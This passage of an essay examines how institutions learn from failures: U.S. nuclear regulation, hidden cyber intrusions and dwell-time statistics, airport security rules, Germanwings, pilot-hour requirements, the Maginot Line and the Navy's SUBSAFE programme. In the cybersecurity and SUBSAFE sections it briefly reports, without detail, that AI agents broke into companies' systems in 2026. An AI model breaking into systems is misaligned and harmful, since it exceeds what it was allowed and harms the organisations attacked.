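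One of the disputed proposals would end the duty to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable", even below the legal limits. In Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026), Nieh compares this duty to a speed limit of 55 with an added order to drive as slowly as is reasonable. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a watchdog group, answers that without the duty companies would lose their incentive to keep up practices that protect workers and the public. According to Reason's *Needlessly Strict Federal Rules on Radiation Exposure Are Stalling Nuclear Power Development* (2025), some researchers at Idaho National Laboratory want to go further than the NRC and raise the public limit fivefold, because studies have generally not shown harm at low doses.

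Health studies would struggle to detect the harm from low doses of radiation. The U.S. National Academies estimated in 2006 that a dose of 10,000 millirem, 100 times the yearly public limit, would give cancer to about one person in 100, while 42 would get cancer from other causes. A small rise in a common disease is hard to detect, which is also why the heart attacks caused by Vioxx stayed hidden. The NRC declined to declare any dose safe. Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026) notes that the agency kept the model in which risk rises in proportion to dose, although the executive order had told it to reconsider.

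Critics worry more about the regulator than about any single rule. The White House now reviews the NRC's safety rules, and the agency has lost many experienced staff. Allison Macfarlane, a former NRC chair, says in *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has another nuclear meltdown* (Nilsen, 2026) that Fukushima showed the need for an independent regulator and that the United States no longer has one. The NRC says its reviews remain independent, and repeated this when it finalised a rule letting applicants reuse test data from military and Energy Department reactors.

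In November 2026 the NRC also narrowed the work of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, to reviews the law requires and to new or notable safety issues. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that the committee would lose its power to recommend a new rule and get an answer within 90 days. The change takes effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections. The committee's chairman endorsed the change. The panel's record is mixed. It was among the bodies that received an engineer's analysis of the Three Mile Island problem more than a year before the accident, but no utility heard about the analysis.

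In March Nilsen reported a proposal, still awaiting the commissioners' approval, to cut annual inspection hours by 40% and emergency preparedness inspections by 56%. The inspectors who work permanently at each plant would stay. Jeremy Groom, an NRC official, defended the cuts by saying that the inspections find few problems because the companies now manage these areas well. An NRC inspector replied that his colleagues had found significant faults the plants had missed, though he did not expect the cuts to cause another major accident. Both may be right, since a plant that expects inspectors tends to fix things before they arrive.

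The agency's spokesman said it could adjust the hours later "based on safety performance". At the worldwide average rate, the country's roughly 95 reactors would have a severe accident about once every 70 years. If looser rules doubled the risk, the average gap would shrink to 35 years, but the change would take decades to detect from accidents alone. The NRC would have to judge performance by precursors and inspection findings, with fewer inspectors to collect them.

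## Cybersecurity: intrusions that stay hidden

A spy who breaks into a computer network tries to stay unnoticed. This differs from reactor accidents and drug injuries, which can take years to explain but are not designed to escape notice. Nothing may be missing after the theft, because the spy copies files and leaves the originals. In these cases visibility, the second of the five conditions for learning from failure, depends partly on an opponent who wants to prevent it.

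### How long intruders stay

Dwell time is the number of days an intruder is inside a network before someone detects the intrusion. The best-known figures come from Mandiant, a security firm, now part of Google, that organisations hire to investigate break-ins. Its annual M-Trends reports give the median dwell time of its cases, so half of them lasted longer:

| Years | Median dwell time in days, year by year |
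|---|---|
| 2011–2015 | 416, 243, 229, 205, 146 |
| 2016–2020 | 99, 101, 78, 56, 24 |
| 2021–2025 | 21, 16, 10, 11, 14 |

Mandiant sells the services that shorten dwell time, and its figures cover only organisations that hired it. The figures also vary widely by region. Computer Weekly's *Average attacker dwell time nearly six months for EMEA, study shows* gives 175 days for Europe, the Middle East and Africa in 2017, against 101 worldwide.

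Intrusions are found sooner partly because defenders have improved and partly because the mix of attacks has changed. When median dwell time, the time an intruder goes undetected, fell to 78 days in 2018, SecurityWeek reported that experts credited this partly to attacks that victims notice quickly. The main example is ransomware, in which criminals lock an organisation's files and demand payment. SiliconANGLE (2024) linked the fall from 16 days to 10 in 2023 to a rise in ransomware from 18% to 23% of cases.

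Ten days is still long enough to do serious damage. Mandiant also tests clients' networks by attacking them with permission, and its testers took an average of five to seven days to reach their objectives, according to Google Cloud.

Median dwell time has risen since 2023. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) attributes the latest rise mainly to espionage and to North Korean IT workers who get jobs at foreign companies under false identities. Both kinds of case had a median dwell time of 122 days.

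### Who notices the intruder

In 2025, the organisations in Mandiant's cases found the first evidence of an intrusion themselves 52% of the time, up from 43% the year before. Outsiders such as the police or a security company told them in 34% of cases, and the attackers told them in the other 14%. Organisations took a median of about nine days to find an intruder themselves and 25 days to learn of one from outsiders, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026). The gap was similar in 2024, when Google Cloud reported 10 days for organisations that found the intruder themselves, 26 for those told by outsiders and 5 for those told by the attackers.

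Ransomware attackers contact their victims because they want money, and 44% of victims first learned of the break-in from the criminals, slightly more than the 41% who found it themselves. A victim who receives a ransom note can't overlook the failure, and the disruption often makes it public as well. In May 2021 a ransomware attack led Colonial Pipeline to shut a pipeline that carried nearly half the fuel used on the American East Coast, and drivers queued for petrol. Ten months later, Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks.

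Extortionists tell their victims about an intrusion in order to demand payment, but spies have no reason to reveal theirs. Overseers who learn from the intrusions they hear about will therefore learn much more about extortion than about espionage.

### Counting only the intruders someone caught

Even the best investigators can measure dwell time only for intrusions that someone has detected, so the statistic leaves out those that remain hidden.

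Suppose 100 intruders enter networks on the same day. Defenders find 80 of them after about 10 days. The other 20 are so careful that each has only a 0.1% chance of discovery on any given day, so each stays hidden for a whole year with probability 0.999³⁶⁵, or about 0.69. After a year, about 14 of the 20 are still inside, but the median dwell time of the 86 that defenders have caught is still about 10 days.

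The median would hardly change if there were 100 careful intruders instead of 20. About 69 of them would still be inside after a year, but the 80 quick discoveries would outnumber the 31 slow ones. A company reading the statistic could not tell whether 14 or 69 intruders were still hidden.

The median can also rise when defenders improve. A team that removes a dozen intruders who had been inside for three years adds those long cases to that year's figures. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, attributed the latest rise to attackers who are better at evading defences, but better searching could also have contributed. Frauds at Arthur Andersen's former clients likewise surfaced more often once people looked harder.

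The median for 2020 left out some of that year's most important intrusions. When it fell to 24 days, RSA Conference's *Under a Month! Organizations Are Detecting Threats Faster than Ever Before* called it a "significant milestone". The median covered investigations up to the end of September 2020. By then Russian intruders had been inside the networks of American government departments for months, through software from the company SolarWinds, but the median did not include the campaign because nobody had yet recognised it.

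### SolarWinds, Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon

SolarWinds makes software for managing computer networks. Intruders entered its systems in September 2019, and from March 2020 the company unknowingly sent its customers an update that let the intruders into their networks. About 18,000 customers installed it. The intruders went further into the networks of about 100 companies and nine US federal agencies, and the United States later blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service.

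The Justice Department came close to uncovering the campaign in May 2020, *Wired* reported three years later. Its staff noticed odd traffic from a server running SolarWinds' software and called in Mandiant. SolarWinds' engineers looked for a flaw but found none. The department had seen a failure but could not trace its cause, and the campaign continued for another six months.

In December 2020 the security company FireEye, which then owned Mandiant, discovered that someone had broken into its network. An employee had questioned why a colleague's account had a second phone registered to it. FireEye traced the break-in to the SolarWinds update and published what other organisations should look for. Within weeks, agencies and companies that had suspected nothing found the same intruders.

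Volt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a Chinese group that entered American communications, energy, transport and water networks. Microsoft and the governments of the United States and four allies disclosed the intrusions in May 2023, and Microsoft dated the group's activity to mid-2021. In February 2024 American agencies said that the group had been inside some networks for at least five years. Many of the targets had little intelligence value, so the agencies concluded that the group was preparing to disrupt them in a crisis or war. China denies involvement.

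One victim was a small electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts. In November 2023 the FBI told the utility about the break-in, and investigators later found that the group had been inside its network for more than 300 days.

Salt Typhoon, another Chinese group, broke into the networks of telephone companies. ITPro's *Salt Typhoon attack on US congressional email system* quotes a White House official who said the group had recorded calls by "very senior" American political figures. The public learned of the intrusions in autumn 2024. American agencies later traced related activity back to at least 2021, and the network company Cisco found that the group had kept its access for more than three years in one case. Jen Easterly, who led the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), said her staff first saw the intruders on federal networks, before anyone connected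 them with the telephone companies.

| Campaign | Earliest known entry | Discovery | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds | September 2019 | December 2020 | FireEye, itself a victim |
| Volt Typhoon | 2019 or earlier | Disclosed in May 2023 | Microsoft and government agencies |
| Salt Typhoon | 2021 or earlier | 2024 | Government agencies and some of the carriers |

Most of these victims learned of the intrusions from someone else. The entry dates are the earliest that investigators could establish, so the intrusions may have stayed hidden for longer.

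Salt Typhoon continued after its exposure. ITPro reported that investigators found it had stayed hidden in National Guard networks for almost a year. The group is also suspected of breaking into the email of congressional committee staff. Officials discovered the intrusion in December 2025, but it was unclear whether the intruders had read the messages.

In a separate group of cases that Mandiant investigated, intruders using one particular hidden program had stayed in the network for an average of 393 days. Many organisations delete their network records after 90 days, so the records would cover less than a quarter of such an intrusion and would not show how it began. Some intruders also erase records, so network investigators, unlike crash investigators with a flight recorder, may be working from evidence that the intruder has altered.

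Without evidence, organisations cannot tell which weakness to repair. Mandiant adds that they may have to assume the intruder took everything and tell their customers so.

### Reporting, reviewing and searching

American reforms have tried to make intrusions more visible in three ways, the first of which is a duty to report them. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) of March 2022 requires organisations in 16 sectors, from hospitals to water systems, to tell CISA about serious incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. Federal News Network's *CISA revives push toward long-awaited cyber incident reporting rules* (2026) describes the law as a reaction to attacks on infrastructure, especially the one on Colonial Pipeline.

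The law takes effect only when CISA issues detailed rules. The agency published a draft in April 2024, and Infosecurity Magazine's *US* (2026) reports that it then missed a legal deadline in October 2025 and a target of May 2026. On 1 October 2026 it sent the final version to the White House, where it was still under review on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). According to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026), the rules should take effect in early 2027. That would make the reform lag after Colonial Pipeline more than five and a half years.

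Part of the delay comes from disagreement over the draft. By one estimate it covered about 316,000 organisations, many of which already report to other regulators. Andrew Garbarino, the Republican who chairs the House homeland security committee, called the draft "not good" because he wanted one reporting duty to replace many. But members of the Republican-controlled House Appropriations Committee urged CISA to finish quickly.

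The duty also cannot cover intrusions that the victim has not noticed, however it is drafted. The 72 hours begin when an organisation reasonably believes that an incident has occurred. Reporting can still expose hidden intruders indirectly. Chris Butera of CISA said that "one organization's detection is another's protection," and CISA may learn from one victim's report what to look for elsewhere.

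In May 2021 President Biden ordered another reform copied from aviation, a Cyber Safety Review Board modelled on the NTSB, and told it to begin with SolarWinds. The Department of Homeland Security set up the board in 2022 but had it start with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. The board never reviewed SolarWinds, which officials said others had already studied closely. Its members served part-time while holding other jobs in government and industry, and unlike the NTSB, it could not compel anyone to give evidence.

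The board's most useful report concerned Chinese intruders who read American officials' email on Microsoft's systems in 2023. Microsoft had not noticed them. The State Department discovered them within about a month because it had paid for more detailed records and set up its own alert. The board concluded in 2024 that the intrusion had been preventable and that Microsoft needed to overhaul its security culture. By then, the intrusion had led Microsoft to agree to give more customers the detailed records at no extra charge, which made later intrusions easier to detect.

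The board was investigating Salt Typhoon when the Trump administration dismissed its members on 20 January 2025, along with those of every other advisory committee in the department. The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB* notes that Salt Typhoon had by then entered at least nine telecommunications companies. The memo ordering the dismissals cited a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources", and Nextgov's *DHS cyber review board cleaned out in Trump move* (2025) reports that the memo invited members to reapply. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin, who had worked with two of the department's committees, argued in *DHS Axes All Advisory Committee Members* (2025) that the move would produce committees that told the department what it wanted to hear. Four senators asked the department to re-establish the board in a letter published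 in the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Call on DHS to Prioritize Cybersecurity* (2025).

The government has much to learn about its own part in Salt Typhoon. Officials withheld a cyber agency report that had warned of weaknesses in telecoms years before the intrusions, according to iTnews' *US was warned of telecom security risks years before Salt Typhoon*. The NTSB was independent when it faulted the FAA over Flight 514, but the department that includes CISA could dismiss the review board's members at will.

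Telecoms regulation followed a short version of Coffee's regulatory sine curve. In January 2025 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that existing law obliged carriers to secure their networks against intruders. In November, under a new chairman, it withdrew the ruling, calling it unlawful and ineffective and citing measures the carriers had taken voluntarily. Older restrictions were also incomplete. SC Media's *Chinese telecom companies retain US network ties despite security concerns* describes a congressional committee's finding that three Chinese state carriers kept equipment and connections in the United States years after the commission had denied or revoked their permission to operate. The committee did not allege that the carriers' employees took part in Salt Typhoon.

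The third way to make intrusions visible is threat hunting, in which analysts assume that an intruder may already be inside and search for behaviour that looks slightly wrong, even though no alarm has gone off. According to SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026), T-Mobile found Salt Typhoon in 2024 after months of searching. Its security chief and three colleagues then went to a data centre in Washington state and cut the affected system's cable. The company largely avoided the widespread breach that other carriers suffered.

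In the made-up example, if analysts hunt for intruders twice a year and each search has a 40% chance of finding each careful intruder, about 5 of the original 20 remain after a year instead of 14. The median dwell time would still be about 10 days, so an executive who judged the hunters by that number would see no benefit from their work. A search that finds nothing is also hard to interpret, since the network may be clean or the intruder may be better than the analysts.

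### Opponents who adapt to each fix

Attackers adapt to fixes, unlike the mountains that airlines' terrain warnings guard against. In Ashby's terms, an intruder who can see the defender's responses can choose a disturbance for which the defender has no response.

In Mandiant's cases, deceptive emails fell from 14% to 6% of known entry methods in a single year as automatic filters improved, while deceptive phone calls rose to 11%. Spy groups have moved towards network equipment that ordinary security software cannot monitor. Ransomware groups now attack backups, because organisations that had learned to keep them could refuse to pay. Kutscher does not consider 2025 the year in which AI directly caused breaches, although AI agents broke into companies' systems in 2026.

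Defenders are also losing time. Mandiant estimates that attackers now exploit a newly discovered software flaw an average of seven days before the maker releases a repair. When attackers exploit a flaw before its repair is released, even customers who install the repair immediately cannot prevent the first failure.

A fix can look more effective than it is when intruders switch to a route that is harder to detect. Suppose defenders notice every intrusion by one route, and a fix blocks 80 of the 100 intruders who use it. Forty of those 80 then get in by another route, where defenders notice only one intrusion in ten. Intrusions fall from 100 to 60, a 40% reduction, but detected intrusions fall from 100 to 24, so defenders believe they have cut intrusions by 76%.

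The fix in that example was still worth making, because forty intruders gave up or failed and the rest had to spend time and money on a new route. Discovering one campaign can also expose many victims at once, as FireEye's discovery did. Correcting defenses after failures works best against criminals, who attack often, need quick payment and reveal themselves when they ask for it. Against spies, it mostly works after someone has found an intrusion by luck or searched for it.

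Scandal-driven reform could fail altogether against a group like Volt Typhoon, if American agencies are right that it hides in infrastructure networks so that it can disrupt them in a war. Such a group does no damage while it waits, so an overseer that acts only on damage has no reason to act. The first visible failure could be the loss of power, water and communications in many places at once, when war would make repairs hardest to organise. The FBI acted before any such failure, announcing in January 2024 that it had, with a court's permission, removed the group's software from hundreds of hijacked American routers. By November, security researchers were reporting that the group had begun to rebuild its network of routers.

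## Airport security and the habit of guarding against the last failure

Terrorists adapt to new defences just as network intruders do, but many airport rules for passengers each respond to one particular attack. Critics call this fighting the last war, because the next attack will probably be different. The criticism is often fair, but a recent attack is also evidence of what attackers can do, and it would be foolish to ignore it.

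On 11 September 2001 hijackers with small knives took over four American airliners and killed nearly 3,000 people. Airlines had trained their crews to cooperate with hijackers, because earlier ones had mostly wanted to land and negotiate. The crews were ready for the hijackers of the 1970s. Reforms since then have followed a similar pattern:

| Date | Method | Main change afterwards |
|---|---|---|
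| September 2001 | Hijackers with knives enter the cockpit | Locked, reinforced cockpit doors |
| December 2001 | Explosives in a passenger's shoes | Passengers take off their shoes |
| August 2006 | Liquid explosives in drink bottles | 100 ml limit on liquids |
| December 2009 | Explosives sewn into underwear | Body scanners at many more airports |
| October 2010 | Explosives in printer cartridges sent as air cargo | Tighter cargo screening |

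None of the four later plots destroyed an aircraft. Passengers and crew overpowered the shoe bomber, police arrested the liquids plotters before they could fly, the underwear bomb failed to explode properly, and a tip from Saudi intelligence led officials to the cartridges.

### Shoes and liquids

Richard Reid, the British man known as the shoe bomber, tried to set off his explosives on a flight from Paris to Miami. American airports began screening shoes soon afterwards, according to Travel Weekly's *It's official*, but the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens air passengers, did not require them to remove their shoes until 2006. The rule lasted until 8 July 2025. In Michigan Public's *Shoes off at the airport?* (2025), Kristi Noem, then secretary of homeland security, credits new technology and several layers of screening for the change.

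Within about two months, the department's inspector general, its internal watchdog, sent Noem an urgent warning that covert tests had shown the scanners could not screen shoes effectively. WTOP News' *Senate Democrat demands that TSA lift its ‘shoes-on’ policy* (2026) describes a letter in which Senator Tammy Duckworth demanded that the TSA restore the old rule and accused it of missing a 90-day legal deadline to say how it would respond. A department spokesperson denied to the *Wall Street Journal* that Noem had ignored the findings. If the inspector general is right, the government dropped the rule before it had another effective way to screen shoes.

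In 1994 Ramzi Yousef hid liquid explosive in a contact lens solution bottle and planted it on a Philippine Airlines flight, where it killed a passenger. Governments did not restrict liquids until 2006, after plotters planned to carry explosives based on hydrogen peroxide onto several flights from Heathrow to North America, hidden in soft drink containers, and assemble the bombs on board. Governments then imposed the limit overnight as a temporary measure.

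Britain has struggled to end the limit on liquids in hand luggage. According to Calder (2026), in *Airport security rules*, Boris Johnson promised in 2019 to ease it at major airports by 2022, and a later government moved the date to June 2024. A week after that deadline, the transport department ordered airports that already had the new scanners to reinstate the limit. Heathrow finished a £1 billion upgrade in January 2026, and Falconer (2026), in *Shannon Airport raises hand luggage liquid limit to 2 litres*, reported a looser limit in Ireland that September. AFAR's *Getting Through Security at London's Heathrow Airport Just Got Much Easier* named Stansted and Manchester among the airports that still had the old limit. The United States has kept its own limit, though officials may let some pre-screened travellers carry full water bottles, according to CBS News' *Some TSA PreCheck travelers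 may be able to bring full water bottles* (2026).

Bruce Schneier, a security expert, calls measures like these security theatre because they reassure passengers without doing much to stop attackers, who can choose another method. He would spend the money on intelligence work, which helps against any kind of plot and exposed the one in 2006. Kip Hawley, who ran the TSA from 2005 to 2009, argued that a limit on liquids can be useful without making a bomb impossible, because small bottles force attackers into more complicated plans, which often fail. The underwear bomb gives his argument some support, since it burned the man wearing it and left the aircraft able to land.

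Screening also does harm that nobody sees at the checkpoint. The economists Garrick Blalock, Vrinda Kadiyali and Daniel Simon estimated that stricter baggage screening in late 2002 caused more than 100 extra road deaths in three months because some travellers drove instead of flying. Like the families of patients who die while a regulator delays a drug, the families of those killed on the road had little reason to blame the rule.

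### The cockpit door and Germanwings

Reinforced cockpit doors have few opponents, and even Schneier approves of them. In 2008 the engineer Mark Stewart and the political scientist John Mueller estimated that the doors cost about $800,000 for each life they saved, compared with $180 million for armed air marshals.

On 24 March 2015 the captain of Germanwings Flight 9525 left the cockpit while the aircraft was cruising over France. About half a minute later the co-pilot set the autopilot to descend from 38,000 feet to 100 feet. People outside the cockpit rang, called, knocked and finally struck the door violently, but could not get in. Ten minutes after the descent began, the aircraft hit a mountainside in the Alps, killing all 150 people on board. Crew can open the door with a code on the keypad outside if both pilots collapse, but a pilot inside can override it. The override is there in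 case hijackers force a crew member to give them the code.

France's air accident investigators concluded in BEA's *Accident on 24 March 2015 at Prads-Haute-Bléone* (2016) that regulators had designed cockpit doors on the assumption that the threat came from outside, and had not fully considered a threat from inside, either at first or when they later refined the rules. "A door cannot address a risk that could be present from both sides," the investigators wrote.

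The regulators had some warning. The BEA found 12 events since 1980 in which a crew member had crashed an aircraft deliberately, might have done so, or had become a danger through mental illness. Seven happened before September 2001, including the 1999 EgyptAir crash, which killed 217 people and whose cause is still disputed. In November 2013 an airliner from Mozambique crashed in Namibia after its captain was left alone in the cockpit. Someone selected a descent on the autopilot three times, and the voice recorder picked up repeated knocking. The crash killed 33 people and closely resembled the one in the Alps 16 months later.

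Even so, the regulators may have been right to put hijackers first. Suppose that unlocked doors would have saved all 183 people on both flights. The attacks of 11 September killed 2,977 victims, so locked doors would still be expected to save more lives than were lost if they have had at least a 6% chance of preventing one attack on that scale. That is a low threshold, although the doors are not the only reason no such attack has happened since. Passengers on the fourth hijacked aircraft fought back after learning by telephone what had happened to the others, and no later hijacker could count on passengers to be passive.

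Three days after the Germanwings crash, Europe's aviation safety agency recommended that airlines keep at least two authorised people in the cockpit at all times. A flight attendant could then open the door for a captain who was locked out, and might deter a suicidal pilot. German pilots' and flight attendants' unions suggested abolishing the rule, and the BEA acknowledged that bringing more people into the cockpit might create new security risks. The BEA also noted that pilots had crashed aircraft with a colleague beside them. German airlines dropped the rule in 2017.

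The BEA recommended no change to the doors because it still considered attacks from outside the greater danger. Its 11 recommendations concerned the handling of pilots' mental health. The co-pilot had concealed his illness, probably because he feared losing his career, and his doctors had not told any authority. Pilots are more likely to admit an illness if doing so won't ruin them, just as they are more likely to report near misses when the regulator protects them.

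### The 1,500-hour rule

On 12 February 2009, Colgan Air Flight 3407 stalled and crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing all 49 people on board and a man in the house it hit. When the stall warning went off, the captain pulled the nose up, which made the stall worse. He had 3,379 hours of flying experience, and the first officer had 2,244.

In 2010 Congress ordered that airline co-pilots hold the same licence as captains, which normally requires 1,500 hours of flying, and the FAA put the rule into force in 2013. Until then a co-pilot could legally start with about 250 hours. Former military pilots can now qualify with 750 hours and graduates of some aviation degrees with 1,000. Both Colgan pilots would easily have met the new requirement, and the NTSB did not name a shortage of hours as a cause. Other parts of the law, on fatigue, practice in recovering from stalls, and a shared database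 of pilots' records, were closer to the board's findings. The database mattered because the captain had failed several flight tests and Colgan did not know about all of them.

The victims' families and the main pilots' union defend the rule. They argue that co-pilots should not learn their trade with passengers on board, and that no comparable American crash happened for almost 16 years. But more than four of those years passed before the rule took effect. The union's members also gained from the rule, because it made pilots scarcer and pushed up pay at regional airlines, which had paid new co-pilots very little.

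Regional airlines say the 1,500-hour rule causes pilot shortages and costs small towns their flights. Critics add that many pilots build up hours by towing banners or teaching beginners in good weather, which is poor preparation for flying an airliner in icing conditions. The Pilot Source Study, run by researchers at several aviation universities in 2010, followed more than 2,000 new pilots through training at regional airlines. Those hired with between 500 and 1,000 hours were among the best performers. However, training results are only a rough guide to safety, and the universities benefit when airlines hire their graduates early. European airlines hire co-pilots with far fewer hours, and their safety record is not obviously worse. Congress kept the rule in 2024.

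### Why reformers choose these rules

Reformers guard against the failure they have just seen for several reasons. One is that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, as the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in *Availability* (1973). They asked 152 people whether each of five letters, including K and R, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of them, because it is easier to think of words that begin with a given letter. A shoe bomb on the news likewise comes to mind much more easily than road deaths spread across a country. The natural remedy is to use figures on how often each kind of harm happens.

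Hindsight makes the cause of a failure look obvious. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Readers who did not know the outcome gave a British victory a chance of about one in three. Those who were told that the British had won said the chance beforehand had been well over half. After the Germanwings crash, the danger of a locked cockpit door looks like something anyone should have seen. In 2002 it was one danger among many, and regulators had to weigh it against the threat of hijackers, whom everyone had just watched succeed. Investigators may also stop looking for other causes once one looks obvious.

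Officials also have to think about blame. Suppose that screening shoes would cut the yearly chance of a shoe bombing from 2% to 1%, and that spending the same money on intelligence would cut the chance of any bombing from 10% to 8%. Intelligence would prevent twice as many attacks, but if an official chooses it and a shoe bomb then goes off, everyone knows which rule would have stopped it. Investigators who do not depend on voters have more freedom to risk such blame. The BEA used that freedom when it declined to recommend new doors after a crash that a different door might have prevented.

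Specific rules are also easier to write and enforce. An inspector can check a logbook for 1,500 hours or a bottle for 100 millilitres, but has no simple way to check whether a pilot will stay calm in a stall. Reformers who want quick compliance therefore tend to regulate what they can count, even when they know something else matters more.

These four causes explain why reformers choose a narrow rule, but even a well-chosen rule can stop being useful when opponents switch methods. The economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler found in 1993 that metal detectors at airports, introduced two decades earlier, had reduced hijackings but that other kinds of hostage-taking had increased. The rule may still be worth having, as it may be when network intruders change their route, but the fall in hijackings overstates how much safer people have become.

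### When the last failure is good evidence

Suppose officials think there is a 10% chance that a terrorist group has learned to make shoe bombs. If it has, they put the chance of an attempt in any given year at 50%, and if it has not, at 1%. The overall chance of an attempt is then about 6% a year. After one attempt, the chance that the group knows the method rises to 85%, and the chance of another attempt in the following year rises to about 43%. The estimated risk is now seven times higher, so checking shoes at once is sensible. Reid did have a partner, Saajid Badat, another British man, who had a similar bomb for a second flight but lost his nerve. Police found the bomb at his home in 2003.

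By the same arithmetic, if nobody checks shoes and five years pass without an attempt, the chance that the group knows the method falls back to about 15%. But if checks deter attempts, officials would see quiet years whether or not the group still knew the method. They would learn almost nothing from those years and would have little reason to end the rule, which could last indefinitely. This may be one reason the temporary limit on liquids is now 20 years old.

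Covert tests provide some of the missing evidence. In 2015, leaked results showed that testers got banned items past TSA checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. Such tests show whether a barrier works, but not whether anyone still wants to get through it.

When an institution faces an opponent, its last failure is best treated as evidence about a method that will become outdated once the opponent sees the defence.

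### What the Maginot Line did

The standard example of preparing for the last war is the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France built along its border with Germany in the 1930s, after losing about 1.4 million soldiers in the First World War. Cardiff University's *The Maginot Line* notes that historians now reject the popular story that the French stayed behind the fortifications while the Germans drove round them, and concentrate on the battles in Belgium and the Netherlands.

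The Maginot Line did much of what its planners wanted. According to EBSCO's *Maginot Line Is Built*, it was supposed to hold the border so that France's mobile forces could advance into Belgium, and the planners expected its strength to steer a German attack there. Some garrisons held out until after France had signed an armistice. Plaques at one fort honour men who passed into enemy hands on 1 July 1940 "without having been defeated", according to History Today's *‘The Maginot Line’ by Kevin Passmore review*.

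The failure came in the Ardennes, a hilly forest north-west of the main fortifications. General Maurice Gamelin thought an invasion there was unlikely and defended the area weakly. In May 1940 German tanks came through the forest, crossed the river Meuse and reached the Channel coast, cutting off the best French and British troops. Those troops had gone into Belgium to meet an attack like that of 1914, so their advance was closer to fighting the last war than the fortifications were. The Allied plan made some sense, because the Germans had intended to make their main attack through central Belgium until February 1940.

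The historian Kevin Passmore writes in Unseen Histories' *What Was The Maginot Line?* that the advance into Belgium owed much to a rejection of defensive thinking. He still partly faults the Line, because its weight within the army hampered the operation and, according to StrategyPage's *Book Review*, because it tied up too many men. The same review traces the legend about the Line to Charles de Gaulle's supporters, who connected it with defeatism because he had argued for mobile warfare. Leaders of the Vichy government, which took over after the defeat, never blamed the Line. Anyone who learned from the legend would have stopped building forts without examining the decision about the Ardennes.

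### SUBSAFE: a rule for a class of failures

On 10 April 1963 the American submarine USS *Thresher* sank during a deep test dive in the Atlantic with 129 people aboard. The Navy never established the exact cause, but Sullivan (2003) gave Congress the Navy's best reconstruction in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*. A shipyard had tested 145 of the boat's about 3,000 brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure and found 14% below standard, which suggests more than 400 bad joints in the whole boat. One or more probably burst in the engine room, where spray shorted out electrical equipment and shut down the reactor. The crew tried to blow water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, but ice probably blocked the pipes.

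Others put more weight on the boat's electrical supply or how the crew ran the dive. According to U.S. Naval Institute research, Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's reactor programme, told the court of inquiry that *Thresher*'s original deep-dive procedure of 1961 had been unsafe and that he had changed it.

Within two months, the Navy created SUBSAFE, a programme that covers every part that keeps the sea out or allows a submarine to surface. A narrower reform would have replaced only the joints. The Navy did not have to know which fault came first, because a boat that stays watertight and can still surface would survive all the suspected ones. American nuclear plants keep portable pumps on the same principle. Legislators who drafted bills after AI agents broke into companies' systems in 2026 also had to choose between addressing the specific fault and addressing the whole class of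 faults.

SUBSAFE leaves fires, weapons and reactors to other programmes. For each part within its boundary, the Navy demands what it calls objective quality evidence, such as signed records of materials, welds and pressure tests. Without those records it will not certify the submarine, however good the work was. NAVSEA, the command that builds and maintains the Navy's ships, traces some metal back to the quarry it came from. The engineers who set the standards, the managers who answer for cost and schedule, and the office that audits the work are independent of one another, so a manager under pressure can't waive a requirement alone.

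Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, or one every three years. It has since lost one, USS *Scorpion*, which sank in 1968 with 99 men. *Scorpion* had no SUBSAFE certificate, and Sullivan said the evidence pointed to a cause that SUBSAFE would not have prevented. The comparison overstates SUBSAFE's effect, because many of the boats lost early on were primitive. From the end of the Second World War to 1963 the Navy lost three submarines, about one every six years, and at that rate it would have lost about ten more by 2024. Better designs and training must explain part of the difference. In 2005 USS *San Francisco* hit an undersea mountain at high speed. The collision killed one sailor and tore open the bow, but the crew surfaced and sailed home.

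According to NAVSEA, investigators of the 2003 loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* named SUBSAFE as one of three programmes that NASA could copy. In the mid-1980s, audits had found faulty work in SUBSAFE itself, and reviewers had concluded that past success had made people complacent and that they had begun to treat standards as goals. The Navy set up the independent safety office in 1985, although it had not lost a certified submarine. To keep people alert, it trains them every year on the loss of *Thresher*. They listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing, and the trainers remind them that people were dying as it happened.

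## Nuclear weapons: control without a first failure

The US Navy created SUBSAFE after losing a submarine, but governments with nuclear weapons have had to guard against an accidental nuclear war without ever having had one. Such a war could start from a false alarm, an accident with a weapon or a launch that no leader ordered. It might destroy the governments that would need to learn from it, so they have had to learn from smaller events, mainly bombs that fell from aircraft and false warnings of attack.

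### Bombs that fell from aircraft

Around 1960 the United States began keeping some B-52 bombers in the air with nuclear weapons on board, so that a surprise attack could not catch them all on the ground. On 24 January 1961 one of them broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two hydrogen bombs. One bomb's parachute opened and its trigger mechanisms engaged, as they would have if the crew had dropped it on purpose.

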